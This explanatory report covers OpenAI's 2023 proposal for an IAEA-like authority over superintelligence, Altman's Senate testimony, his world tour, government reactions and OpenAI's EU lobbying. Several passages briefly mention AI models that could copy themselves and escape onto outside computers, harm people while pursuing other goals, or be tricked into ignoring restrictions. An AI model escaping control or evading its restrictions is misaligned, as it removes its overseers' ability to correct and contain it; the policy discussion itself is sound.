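# OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence" post and Sam Altman's 2023 world tour

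## What OpenAI proposed on 22 May 2023

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) is a short policy post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three co-founders of the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. It is about superintelligence, meaning future AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI roughly as capable as people across most tasks. The founders argued that an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, would probably one day have to oversee projects to build superintelligence.

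OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and was still governed by one in the spring of 2023. ChatGPT had been out for just under six months and had become the fastest-growing app ever, according to Inquirer Business' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023). Of the three co-founders who wrote the post, Altman was chief executive, Brockman president and Sutskever chief scientist, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*. Altman was partway through a world tour, meeting heads of government. In their acknowledgments, the three named six people with ties to the company: policy staff Miles Brundage, Jade Leung and Anna Makanju; co-founders John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba; and board member Helen Toner.

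The IAEA dates from 1957. In mid-2023 it had 176 member states, according to People Matters' *UN Secretary-General backs idea of global AI watchdog modelled after nuclear agency*. It promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that nobody diverts it to weapons, through a system called safeguards. States declare the nuclear material they hold, the agency reviews their accounts, and inspectors visit the sites to verify the figures. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) doubted the comparison with AI but wrote that safeguards provide confidence that the material stays out of weapons and that states cannot use the facilities to develop them. The agency cannot punish a state on its own, but its board reports violations to the UN Security Council.

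### The Senate hearing six days earlier

On 16 May Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of current AI. Hendrix (2023) published the exchange in *Transcript* the same day. The testimony is more concrete about much of what the founders left vague in the post.

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what rules they would impose as king or queen for a day. Altman said he would create an agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take the licence away. Under licensing, a developer needs a government's permission before building or releasing certain AI systems. He would also write safety standards as tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and require independent experts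 to audit whether the model complied. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were for the approach to AGI rather than for what models could do at the time.

A scheme of this kind needs a threshold of ability above which the special rules apply. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where it should lie, Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though the figure would have to change as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred to define the threshold by capability, which he thought would be harder but more accurate. Asked for examples, he gave a model that can manipulate what people do or believe, and a model that could help create novel biological agents.

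The IAEA came up when Senator Dick Durbin pointed out that an American agency could do nothing about AI from abroad. Marcus wanted an international body. Altman agreed, said that the United States should act first, and cited the IAEA as precedent. He thought the idea was workable because few companies make competitive AI chips and the United States has power over them. He was less firm when Senator Lindsey Graham asked about China. Altman told him that the answer "doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization", so long as some set of controls had global effect.

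### Where the idea came from

Altman had been making parts of this case since March 2015, when he ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator (Dataconomy, *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon*, 2015). In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), he feared that a machine could wipe people out without any ill will while pursuing some other goal, since most goals could make use of resources that people need. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he asked all governments to regulate "superhuman machine intelligence" and wanted a new American agency, because the US government had lost the technology industry's trust. He proposed that regulators look around the world for groups that seemed to be training such a machine or getting help from one, and that companies periodically show their current capabilities. Past a certain point, developers might have to work on computers cut off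 from any network and have a person approve each round of a program's self-improvement. He was not optimistic that these precautions would stop anything except accidents.

In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had already called for independent audits of new systems before release and, at some point, for outside review before training began. It suggested that the most advanced efforts might agree to limit how fast they increased the compute behind new models, and said major governments should have "insight about training runs above a certain scale". The May post went considerably further by proposing an inspectorate with power over developers.

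Marcus and Reuel had already proposed an international AI agency in April 2023, in *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, published in *The Economist*. They called for a "global, neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI", backed by governments, companies, universities and civil society, as Marcus later quoted in *A CERN for AI and the global governance*. They too pointed to the IAEA and its inspection rights, and to the International Civil Aviation Organization as a milder model, according to The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI*. The same month, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, predicted in a television interview that countries would develop treaties on AI over time, according to Neowin's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls for global AI regulations*. Altman knew of the Marcus and Reuel proposal or a similar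 one. In *Controlling AI*, Marcus (2023) recalled that Altman privately expressed support just before the Senate hearing. Marcus replied that he should tell the senators, but did not expect him to do it.

### Three ideas

The founders write that it is "conceivable" that within ten years AI systems will exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They attach no probability to this forecast. It is also unclear whether such systems would count as superintelligence or only as AGI, so the forecast does not establish when the proposed rules would start to apply. The founders use it to support their case for acting early. They think it is too late to react after the fact when a technology might carry existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, and they cite nuclear energy and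 synthetic biology as comparisons.

The post then sets out three ideas as "initial thinking". One is that the leading developers should coordinate, which could happen in two ways. Major governments could set up a single project that many existing efforts would join, ending the race between them. Or the developers could stay separate and agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year, with a new organisation to back the agreement.

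The second route would limit capability, which nobody had an agreed way to measure, whereas OpenAI's February suggestion was to limit compute, which an outsider can count in chips and hours. The second route is also in some tension with Altman's Senate testimony. Thousands of people had signed an open letter that spring asking for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. Altman told Senator Josh Hawley that the letter had the wrong frame and that audits and safety standards mattered more than a "calendar clock pause". An annual limit is also based on the calendar, though it would slow developers rather than stop them.

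The authority is the best-known of the three ideas. Any effort above a threshold of capability, "or resources like compute", would come under an international body with these powers:

- to inspect systems
- to require audits
- to test whether a system complies with safety standards
- to restrict the degree of deployment, which presumably means how widely and to whom a developer may release a system
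- to set levels of security, which presumably means how well a developer must guard the system against theft

The founders' own list ends in "etc.", so it was never meant to be complete.

To help an inspectorate know where to look, the founders propose tracking compute and energy use, which they say "could go a long way" and gives them some hope that the plan is practicable. The reasoning resembles that of nuclear safeguards, where inspectors track uranium and plutonium because a weapon cannot be made without them. A very large training run needs many specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and both leave traces. But compute is only an indirect measure of capability. As algorithms improve, the same chips yield a stronger system, which is why Altman had told Ossoff that any compute threshold would have to change.

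The founders expected this authority "eventually" and gave no date. Companies could begin by voluntarily adopting parts of what it might one day require. Individual countries could then put the rules into law, and the licensing agency that Altman had described to the Senate would fit at this stage. The international body would come last. The founders wanted it to concentrate on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. Marcus and Reuel wanted their agency to deal with misinformation, privacy and fairness as well. The narrower remit has a diplomatic advantage, since governments that disagree about speech might still agree about extinction, though the founders do not spell this out.

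The last idea is research into how to make a superintelligence safe, which the founders call an open question. OpenAI set up a team to work on it in July 2023. The authority depends on the answer more than the founders acknowledge. Nobody knew in May 2023 what a safe superintelligence would look like, and inspectors can test a system against a safety standard only if somebody knows that.

### What stays outside

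The founders wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without the kind of regulation they described, "including burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". Their list of the authority's powers does not include licensing, so this mention is the only sign that they expected it above the threshold. They judged the risks of existing systems to be similar to those of other internet technologies and thought society's usual approaches adequate. They feared that strict rules for weak systems would draw attention away from the dangerous ones.

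Some readers took the exemption to be the post's real content. The blog Jabberwocking put superintelligence the better part of 20 years away and called a plan to regulate nothing else "pie in the sky". The founders' own forecast is shorter, at ten years, but the complaint has a point. In February OpenAI had said that efforts like its own should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, yet in May it described audits as a burden from which systems like its own should be free. The two positions are consistent only if the February audits were to be voluntary. The post also leaves out what Altman said at the Senate. His sample thresholds there were persuasion and help with biological weapons, and a model could reach either well short of superintelligence. He also conceded that a smaller model can still cause great harm and that small developers would have to comply with some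 rules.

The founders write that the most powerful systems need "strong public oversight" and that people around the world should democratically decide on the bounds and defaults of AI systems. Within those bounds, each user should have a lot of control. The founders admit that they do not know how to design a mechanism for such decisions and promise experiments, for which OpenAI soon offered grants. AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power* reported that Brockman told a San Francisco conference around the same time that the company was looking to Wikipedia for inspiration. It is unclear how a worldwide democratic decision on bounds would fit with each country's right to decide what an AI may say.

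### Why build it at all

The founders then ask why OpenAI is building a technology that they say might end humanity. Their first reason is that they expect it to bring astonishing economic growth and a better quality of life. They see early signs of this in education, creative work and personal productivity.

Their second reason is that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult. They say that its upsides are tremendous, the cost of building it falls every year, more and more actors are building it, and technology is already heading towards it. Stopping it, they write, would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail.

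This argument is in tension with the authority they had just proposed. To inspect every project above a threshold, the authority would have to find them all, including hidden ones. Enforcing a ban on superintelligence would require the same thing. If tracking chips and electricity is enough to find a secret project that is evading inspection, it is enough to find one that is evading a ban, and if it isn't, the authority fails too. The yearly limit on capability growth is even more clearly similar to a ban, because a limit of zero is a halt and takes the same inspectors to enforce.

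Altman's other statements weaken the argument further. In 2015 he had asked regulators to search the world for groups training superhuman machines, which amounts to global surveillance. The post also describes the number of actors as "rapidly increasing", but six days earlier he had told the Senate that only a small number of companies would have the resources to train true frontier models. He saw some benefit in having few companies to watch.

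The better reasons for preferring inspection to a ban concern incentives. Developers who can build lawfully under supervision have less reason to hide than those who are banned from building, and governments that hope to share the gains have more reason to sign an agreement. A permanent ban would also have to hold while breaking it became cheaper every year. The proposed authority would face the same problem, since a dangerous system may one day need no more compute than a harmless one needs now. In February OpenAI had written that stopping AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable. The case against stopping seems to rest mostly on the claim that it is undesirable, and the argument about surveillance adds little to that claim.

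### Three projects under the proposal

The table lists the duties that the founders' post would place on three examples once the authority existed: a small open-source model released by volunteers, a model about as capable as GPT-4, and an imagined project to build a superintelligence.

| Duty | Small open-source model | GPT-4-class model | Superintelligence project |
|---|---|---|---|
| International inspection | None | None | Yes |
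| Compulsory audits | None | None | Yes |
| Tests against safety standards | None | Voluntary at most | Yes |
| Limits on deployment | None | None | Yes, if the authority imposes them |
| Required level of security | None | None | Yes |
| Tracking of compute and energy | Negligible | Probably | Yes |
| Yearly limit on capability growth | None | Unclear | Yes, unless governments run a joint project |
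| Ordinary national law | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The outer columns are easy to fill in, because the volunteers are plainly below any "significant" threshold and the authority is meant for projects like the superintelligence one. The GPT-4-class model would be exempt, because the founders say that the risks of today's systems need no special treatment, but two entries in its column are still uncertain. Somebody has to count the compute in a large training run to know that it is below the threshold, so some tracking would probably apply to models that are otherwise exempt. The founders also apply the yearly limit to capability "at the frontier", and in May 2023 GPT-4 was the frontier. Read literally, the limit would govern the step from GPT-4 to its successor, even if both models were otherwise exempt. The founders may have meant it to start only when superintelligence was close, but they do not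 say so.

### What the founders left open

The post gives no figure for the threshold or the yearly growth rate. It also does not say whether the threshold should be measured by compute or capability. That choice could determine whether a project is covered, since an efficient project might pass a capability threshold while staying under a compute limit.

The founders also do not say which countries would have to join before the authority could work, or what would happen to a project in a country that stayed out. They do not mention China, which Graham used as his example at the hearing.

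"Governance of superintelligence" names no sanctions. The international authority it proposes may "place restrictions", but the post does not cover a developer that ignores them or a government that protects such a developer. By contrast, the American agency Altman proposed could revoke a licence and so put a company out of business.

The proposal's largest gap is that it doesn't specify who would set the threshold, write the safety standards, fix the growth rate and judge whether a system has passed. Governments could do it, or the authority's own staff, or the developers who understand the systems best. The founders want the public to have the say over bounds and over deployment of the most powerful systems, but have no mechanism for it. At the Senate hearing, Marcus had warned of regulatory capture, in which the rules end up serving big companies and keeping out small ones. Senator Richard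 Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said Congress could create ten new agencies, but companies would "run circles around 'em" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise. The post also leaves out who would pay for the authority and where it would find its experts.

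## Altman's meetings with governments, May and June 2023

Altman announced the tour on Twitter at the end of March 2023, nearly eight weeks before the post. He wanted to meet OpenAI's users and developers, and hoped to see policymakers along the way. He was already saying then that a good future for AGI would need an effective global regulatory framework, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI CEO Who Created ChatGPT to Visit Seoul*. He was also looking for places to open offices.

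### Sixteen cities or twenty-five

Published counts of the stops differ. Business Today (2023) listed 16 cities on five continents. ETCentric's *OpenAI’s Altman Talks Up Machine Learning on Global Tour* (2023) listed the same 16 plus Melbourne. The Asia Business Daily reported 17 countries, which matches ETCentric's list because each of the 17 cities is in a different country. After the trip, OpenAI's *Insights from global conversations* (2023) gave 25 cities in 22 countries on six continents.

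Stops missing from the announcement explain the gap. According to press reports, Altman also visited Portugal, Poland, Sweden, Jordan and Qatar, which brings the original 17 countries to 22. He also went to Berlin, Jerusalem and Abu Dhabi, which are in countries already on the list. If he kept every announced stop and visited one city in each extra country, the total is 25 cities. Both totals match OpenAI's, though its report has no list of stops to check them against.

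### The route

Before the tour, Altman met Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, in Tokyo on 10 April (Taipei Times, 2023). Japan's chief cabinet secretary said afterwards that the two had discussed AI's progress, merits and risks, including risks to privacy and copyright (Newshub, 2023). After the meeting, Altman said he was considering opening an office in Japan.

The tour proper began in Toronto on Monday 15 May. Altman said there that it was "exhausting to always talk about the downsides and not the upsides", as Brownell reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman talks about AI’s promise and peril* (2023). That evening he was in Washington, showing ChatGPT to 60 members of the House of Representatives over dinner. The next day he testified at the Senate hearing, briefed the Senate Intelligence Committee and dined with more than a dozen senators. No other stop included such extensive meetings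 with officials. The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023) reported that he had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress since ChatGPT's release. He had also met Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House in early May.

Altman next went to Rio de Janeiro and then Lagos, the only scheduled stop in Africa, where he met government representatives, entrepreneurs and students, according to Semafor. Curto News' *Creator of ChatGPT travels the world to defend AI* reports that he went on to Lisbon, where the Bilderberg group, a private annual conference of politicians and business leaders, was meeting.

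Altman reached Madrid on 22 May, the day OpenAI published the post. The Recursive's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* dates his talk at the University of Warsaw to 23 May, and the French president's office expected him in Paris the same day. He was in London on 24 May, in Munich on 25 May after a stop in Berlin, and in Paris again on 26 May. At the end of the month he took part in talks between the European Union and the United States in Luleå, Sweden. Officials there promised a draft of a voluntary AI code of conduct within weeks, according to The Star's *EU, US to ready voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023). He then went to Brussels.

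In the week starting 5 June, Altman visited Israel, Jordan, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India and South Korea. He was in Tokyo by 12 June and had yet to visit Singapore, Indonesia and Australia, so the trip lasted somewhat longer than the four weeks OpenAI states.

### The leaders he met

Most of what is known about these conversations comes from brief official statements or from Altman himself. The Spanish and British governments published accounts in La Moncloa's *The President of the Government of Spain advocates guaranteeing Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Polskie Radio's *OpenAI eyes Poland for new office location, praises local IT talent* (2023) quoted the Polish prime minister's office. The Star's *France's Macron to host meeting with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman in Paris* (2023) carries an announcement made before the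 French meeting, and The Vibes' *OpenAI boss urges EU to be ‘proactive’ with AI regulation* (2023) gives only Altman's description of the German one.

European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen tweeted about her meeting with Altman (Goyal, *EU chief meets Open AI CEO, says 'We must mitigate AI risks'*, 2023). JNS's *OpenAI CEO visits Israel to discuss AI’s opportunities and risks* (2023) quoted both sides of the talk in Jerusalem. PMIndia, the website of India's prime minister, carried a tweet. Quartz observed that Altman's Twitter feed filled with photographs of him beside world leaders. The photographs confirm that he met them but don't show what they discussed.

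| Date | Place | Leader | Office | Subjects of the talk | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Madrid | Pedro Sánchez | Prime minister of Spain (head of government) | Growth, risks to democracy, the EU AI Act, a global supervisory body | Spanish government, in La Moncloa |
| About 23 May | Poland | Mateusz Morawiecki | Prime minister of Poland (head of government) | Openings for Polish companies, legal rules for AI | His office, in Polskie Radio |
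| 23 May | Paris | Emmanuel Macron | President of France (head of state) | France's place in the AI race, European and international regulation | His office in advance, in The Star; Altman afterwards |
| 24 May | London | Rishi Sunak | Prime minister of the United Kingdom (head of government) | Safety measures, risks up to "existential threats", international collaboration | Joint statement, in UK Government |
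| By 25 May | Berlin | Olaf Scholz | Chancellor of Germany (head of government) | Balance between regulation and innovation | Altman, in The Vibes |
| 1 June | Brussels | Ursula von der Leyen | President of the European Commission (neither) | AI's benefits, risks and the need for trust | Her tweet, in Goyal |
| 5 June | Jerusalem | Isaac Herzog | President of Israel (head of state) | Threats to humanity, AI for the common good, Israel's role | Both men, in JNS |
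| 8 June | New Delhi | Narendra Modi | Prime minister of India (head of government) | AI in India's technology sector, young people | His tweet, in PMIndia |
| About 9 June | Seoul | Yoon Suk Yeol | President of South Korea (both) | No published detail found | Quartz, for the meeting alone |

The Spanish account comes closest to the post. According to La Moncloa, "the chief executive" defended the need for a global supervisory body for AI. The phrase could mean Altman, but it almost certainly means Prime Minister Sánchez, because the surrounding sentences are about Spain's own policies. He argued for such a body on the same day that OpenAI proposed one, though it is unclear which of the two men raised the idea. Sánchez linked it to the EU AI Act and Spain's Charter of Digital Rights. The statement covers risks to democracy and transparency but does not mention superintelligence.

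The emphasis was different again in India. At a newspaper's event in New Delhi on 7 June, Altman recommended "some nationally funded AI effort" and research that would improve services such as health care (Phartiyal, 2023). In his tweet, Modi welcomed collaborations that could speed up India's digital transformation and did not mention regulation.

Altman and OpenAI also met officials below the top level. In Israel, Altman saw the education minister, Yoav Kisch, but not Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Israeli media reported that Altman had refused to meet Netanyahu, but OpenAI denied this and said that Netanyahu's office had never asked. Sheikh Maktoum bin Mohammed, a deputy ruler of Dubai, tweeted about a meeting on 6 June. OpenAI met the staff of Margrethe Vestager, a vice-president of the European Commission, on 31 May. Henning's *Documents related to 31.05.2023 meeting with OpenAI*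 (2023) shows that the Commission later released minutes to a member of the public who asked for them.

### Downing Street, 24 May

Sunak met three chief executives together: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Chloe Smith, the secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, joined them. The government then published a joint statement from the prime minister and the companies' leaders.

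According to the statement, the four discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". They also discussed safety measures, voluntary steps the companies were considering, and ways for countries to work together on AI safety and regulation. Sunak said that AI safety would increasingly be an international endeavour, as the G7 countries had agreed, and that Britain was well placed to lead the discussion. The chief executives agreed to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a government unit with an initial £100 million. The taskforce was to advance approaches to AI safety and help bring AI into public services. The statement does not mention an international authority, a capability threshold or licences.

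Two weeks later, on 7 June, the British government announced that it would host the first global summit on AI safety that autumn.

The evidence is too weak to credit Altman with this sequence. It is unclear from the statement who brought up existential threats. Any of the three guests could have, since all three signed a public warning about extinction six days later. The taskforce's funding did not result from the meeting, because the government had announced it in April. Sunak may also have needed no encouragement to want Britain at the front of international talks.

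Among the official accounts of Altman's meetings, only the one covering his joint meeting with DeepMind and Anthropic mentions existential risk. The accounts of his talks without those companies, in Madrid, Warsaw, Paris, Brussels and New Delhi, do not. This is weak evidence, because the accounts are short and each government chose what to leave out. It still suggests that the British government was persuaded more by three rival laboratories giving the same warning, or by a prime minister already inclined to hear it, than by Altman's personal advocacy.

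### What he said in public

On stage Altman mostly repeated the post, sometimes with more urgency. The founders had written that the world would "eventually" need an authority. But in Munich on 25 May, according to the Technical University of Munich's own report, *OpenAI founder visits Munich* (2023), he called an international framework a very good idea and said "we should start with that as soon as we can". He cited the international atomic energy body as an example and again opposed a pause in development.

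His fullest answer came the next day at Station F, a start-up campus in Paris. adnanelhb's *A conversation with OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman* (2023), an attendee's partial transcript made with OpenAI's speech-recognition software, records the exchange. Someone in the audience doubted that anyone could regulate AI globally once capable models had spread everywhere. Altman agreed that it was impossible to stop smaller, weaker models from spreading, but said this was fine because their benefits would far outweigh their harms. For him, the important question was whether a global regulatory framework for frontier systems could avoid the existential risks. He said that closely supervising the few systems capable of superintelligence would give society time to prepare for the many that followed.

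A framework of this kind buys time but cannot contain the technology for good, and Altman himself predicted instability from the later spread.

Two of Altman's other answers that day bear on whether inspectors could do their job. He said that licensing frameworks and safety standards "make total sense", but he objected to rules that demand a perfect guarantee, such as that nobody can ever trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. OpenAI did not know how to build such a model. When an audience member asked for the three main dangers of AI, he declined to rank them and called anyone who claimed certainty "naive at best". Inspectors would need such a list, though he may well have been right that nobody could be certain of it.

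On 30 May, between his stops in Paris and Brussels, Altman signed a one-sentence public statement, as Meyer reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023). The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but proposes no policy. Herzog brought up the statement when they met in Jerusalem the following week, and praised Altman for speaking openly about the technology's disadvantages.

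In Abu Dhabi on 6 June, Altman returned to the nuclear comparison. "We face existential risk," he told the audience, and he cited the IAEA as an example of the world agreeing to put guard rails around a very dangerous technology. He said AI was not that dangerous yet but could become so fast. Euronews' *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for an international agency*, which carried the Associated Press report, said Altman hoped the Emirates could "play a real role". The head of an Emirati AI company said from the same stage that his country would be central to regulating AI worldwide. The Emirates are an autocracy that tightly controls speech. The founders' post had called for democratic decisions about the limits of AI, and Altman did not explain how such a government would fit in.

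The post did not mention China, and Altman's tour did not stop there. He partly made up for this on 10 June, when he spoke by video link to researchers at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research institute. He called for cooperation between the United States and China and wanted Chinese researchers to help make AI safe.

On 12 June, Altman told students in Tokyo that he had begun the trip sceptical that global cooperation to reduce existential risk was possible in the short term, but was now "quite optimistic we can get it done". Inquirer's *OpenAI CEO says ‘optimistic’ on global AI coordination* (2023) noted that he gave no details of the conversations behind his optimism. By then the public results were a British summit, a voluntary transatlantic code, and the Spanish prime minister's support for a world body. No government had offered to let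 foreign inspectors into its laboratories, which a body modelled on the IAEA would require.

### The quarrel with the European Union

While Altman was asking for global rules, the EU was drafting the most advanced set of actual ones, the AI Act. The draft sorted AI systems by risk and placed heavy duties on those it classed as "high risk". Altman told reporters in London on 24 May that he had many criticisms of it. He said OpenAI would try to comply, "but if we can't comply with them, we will cease operations" (*Financial Times*, quoted in The Vibes).

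European lawmakers reacted fiercely, according to The Next Web (2023). The remark irked Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner. His officials soon announced that he would meet Altman in San Francisco in June to discuss how OpenAI would carry out the law. Breton also wanted OpenAI to join a pact of companies that would apply the rules before they were enforced, which officials expected to happen in 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *EU's Breton to discuss AI rules with OpenAI CEO in June* (2023).

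Altman retreated on 26 May, two days after the remark, tweeting that OpenAI was excited to continue operating in Europe and had "no plans to leave". In Paris that day he said that the company planned to comply and just wanted to make sure that it was "technically able to". His tone had changed more than his position, though news reports called this a reversal. He dropped the threat he had made in London to leave if OpenAI tried to comply and failed, but he still said that the company intended to comply and still expressed doubt about whether it could.

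On 20 June, documents about OpenAI's earlier dealings with the EU became public. The magazine *TIME* had obtained them from the European Commission through freedom of information requests, and Perrigo described them in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). They date mainly from 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels that June and worried that the law would class general-purpose systems, which people can put to many uses, as high risk by default. In September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper. It contained four main requests:

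- **General-purpose systems.** OpenAI argued that a model such as GPT-3 was not high risk in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. Parliament's text, which it approved on 14 June 2023, left out earlier wording that treated such systems as inherently high risk. It gave "foundation models", meaning powerful systems trained on large amounts of data, a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material.
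- **Text and images that pass for human work.** An amendment would have made systems that generate these high risk. OpenAI wanted it scrapped and thought that the Act's labelling rules were enough. The amendment does not appear in Parliament's text.
- **Schools and employers.** OpenAI wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions for a person to check. Legislators later added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now said that it "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".
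- **Safety updates.** The company wanted to be able to change a system quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment first. Perrigo does not report what became of this request.

Sarah Chander of the campaign network European Digital Rights, who read the white paper for *TIME*, said, "They got what they asked for." That is fair for the first three requests, but OpenAI's paper was not necessarily the reason. Microsoft and Google, which had far more influence in Brussels, had also lobbied for lighter obligations on general-purpose systems. The text was Parliament's position for a final round of negotiations and was not yet law.

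OpenAI replied that it had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers, that the Act had changed substantially since then, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. A spokesperson added that the company had backed the foundation-model category, a late addition to the Act.

The documents contradict the post less directly than the contrast between OpenAI's public and private statements suggests. In the post, the founders asked for strict control of future superintelligence and light regulation of less capable systems, and OpenAI was already asking Brussels for that light regulation in 2022. The documents conflict more sharply with Altman's Senate testimony, in which he favoured compulsory tests and outside audits. A Commission source recalled that OpenAI's staff, in their first meeting, "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". In the white paper, OpenAI answered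 that question mainly by describing its own safety measures. Leufer objected that OpenAI boasted of these measures but would not accept them as a legal minimum.

### OpenAI's own account

On 29 June OpenAI published its report on the trip. Its team had met "dozens of senior policymakers and heads of state" and described what they said as "remarkably consistent". Leaders wanted their citizens to benefit from AI, with guardrails against both present and future risks. They wanted the leading laboratories to make safety commitments and to continue talking with them. They were also "supportive of exploring a global framework to manage powerful future AI systems".

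OpenAI names none of these policymakers, so nobody can check the claim for each one. Published accounts support it for some of them. Sánchez went further than "exploring", and Sunak discussed avenues for international collaboration. Neither Modi nor Morawiecki's office published anything about a global framework, and Yoon's view is unknown. OpenAI's wording is also much weaker than the founders' proposal, because a government can support exploring a framework without accepting inspections, limits on deployment or any authority above its own.

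The company's plans at the end of the report are even weaker. It promised better performance in languages other than English, continued work on testing models before release, tools for tracing AI-generated content, and support for AI literacy, but its plans do not include an international authority.

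## How politicians, nuclear experts and critics received the proposal

António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations, gave the idea its most prominent endorsement on 12 June 2023, three weeks after the post. He favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, according to a Reuters report carried by MalaysiaNow, but said that only member states could create one. His prepared speech that day, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (2023), was more reserved. He said that the alarm about AI was "loudest from the developers who designed it" and that the world had to take their warnings seriously, but most of the speech was about hatred and lies on social media.

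In July Guterres told the Security Council that he welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN body on AI. According to the United Nations, he named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as possible models. The IAEA sends inspectors, the aviation body writes standards that countries apply to their own airlines, and the climate panel summarises research. Member states eventually chose something like the climate panel. The new body can advise governments but cannot inspect laboratories. Guterres presented 40 nominees for it in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*.

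In Britain, interest in the idea rose and fell within about a month. PTI's *UK PM Rishi Sunak planning global AI watchdog* (2023), citing *The Times*, reported on 3 June that Sunak was considering a global AI authority in London, modelled on the IAEA. He took the idea to Washington the following week, along with plans for a summit and an international research body, according to the Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden*. Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK* noted doubts about whether Britain still had enough influence outside the EU, since it was not part of the transatlantic talks in Luleå. Neither Sunak nor President Joe Biden mentioned a watchdog in the opening statements of *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023). Sunak said only that they had agreed to work together on AI safety, "including multilaterally".

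On 4 July the MP Greg Clark asked Sunak whether his summit would be for like-minded countries or open to everyone, like the IAEA. Sunak preferred like-minded countries. "We are a long way from anyone establishing an IAEA equivalent for AI," he said, according to the UK Parliament transcript. He was more open to national rules, though he would not promise a bill. His examples of possible safeguards included "the reporting and licensing of large training runs", which is close to what Altman had asked the US Senate for.

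India came closest to rejecting the proposal. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, its minister of state for information technology, said that if a "United Nations of AI" ever came about, "more power to it", but that India would meanwhile do what was right for its own citizens. *Sam Altman meets PM Modi* (Das, 2023) reported that Chandrasekhar kept to this position after Altman's visit and said India would regulate AI according to the harm it does to users. No government is known to have rejected the proposal outright, but OpenAI had not published a treaty text for governments to accept or reject.

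### What inspectors would count

Nuclear safeguards depend on a measure called the significant quantity, which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The figure is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. It rises to 75 kilograms for uranium with less than 20% of that isotope, because the material would need further enrichment. The figures allow for losses during manufacture. Inspectors also have goals for how soon they should detect a diversion, with what probability, and with how few false alarms. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an advisory group proposed numbers for these goals in 1977 as planning guidelines, not requirements.

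Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships 80. Inspectors should find 520. They weigh containers, take samples and compare the result with the plant's books. If they find 511, the plant must explain the gap, because more than a "significant quantity" is missing, which is the 8 kilograms the agency reckons is enough for a bomb. If they find 517, the gap may be a measurement error. The method is less reliable at bigger plants. At a plant that handled 8,000 kilograms a year and measured it to within 1%, a thief could take 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, without exceeding the margin of error. Inspectors therefore use seals and cameras as well as scales.

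An AI inspector would track chips, electricity and training runs. The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it uses, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). An inspector can estimate this from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran, and check the estimate against the electricity bill.

| | Nuclear material | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Kilograms of plutonium and uranium | Chips, electricity, FLOP per training run |
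| Amount that matters | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | No agreed figure |
| Signs of secret work | Traces of the material itself | Chip purchases, power demand |
| What a cheat could hide | An undeclared plant or stockpile | Undeclared chips, or training that looks like ordinary use |
| Copying | Impossible | Easy once a model is finished |

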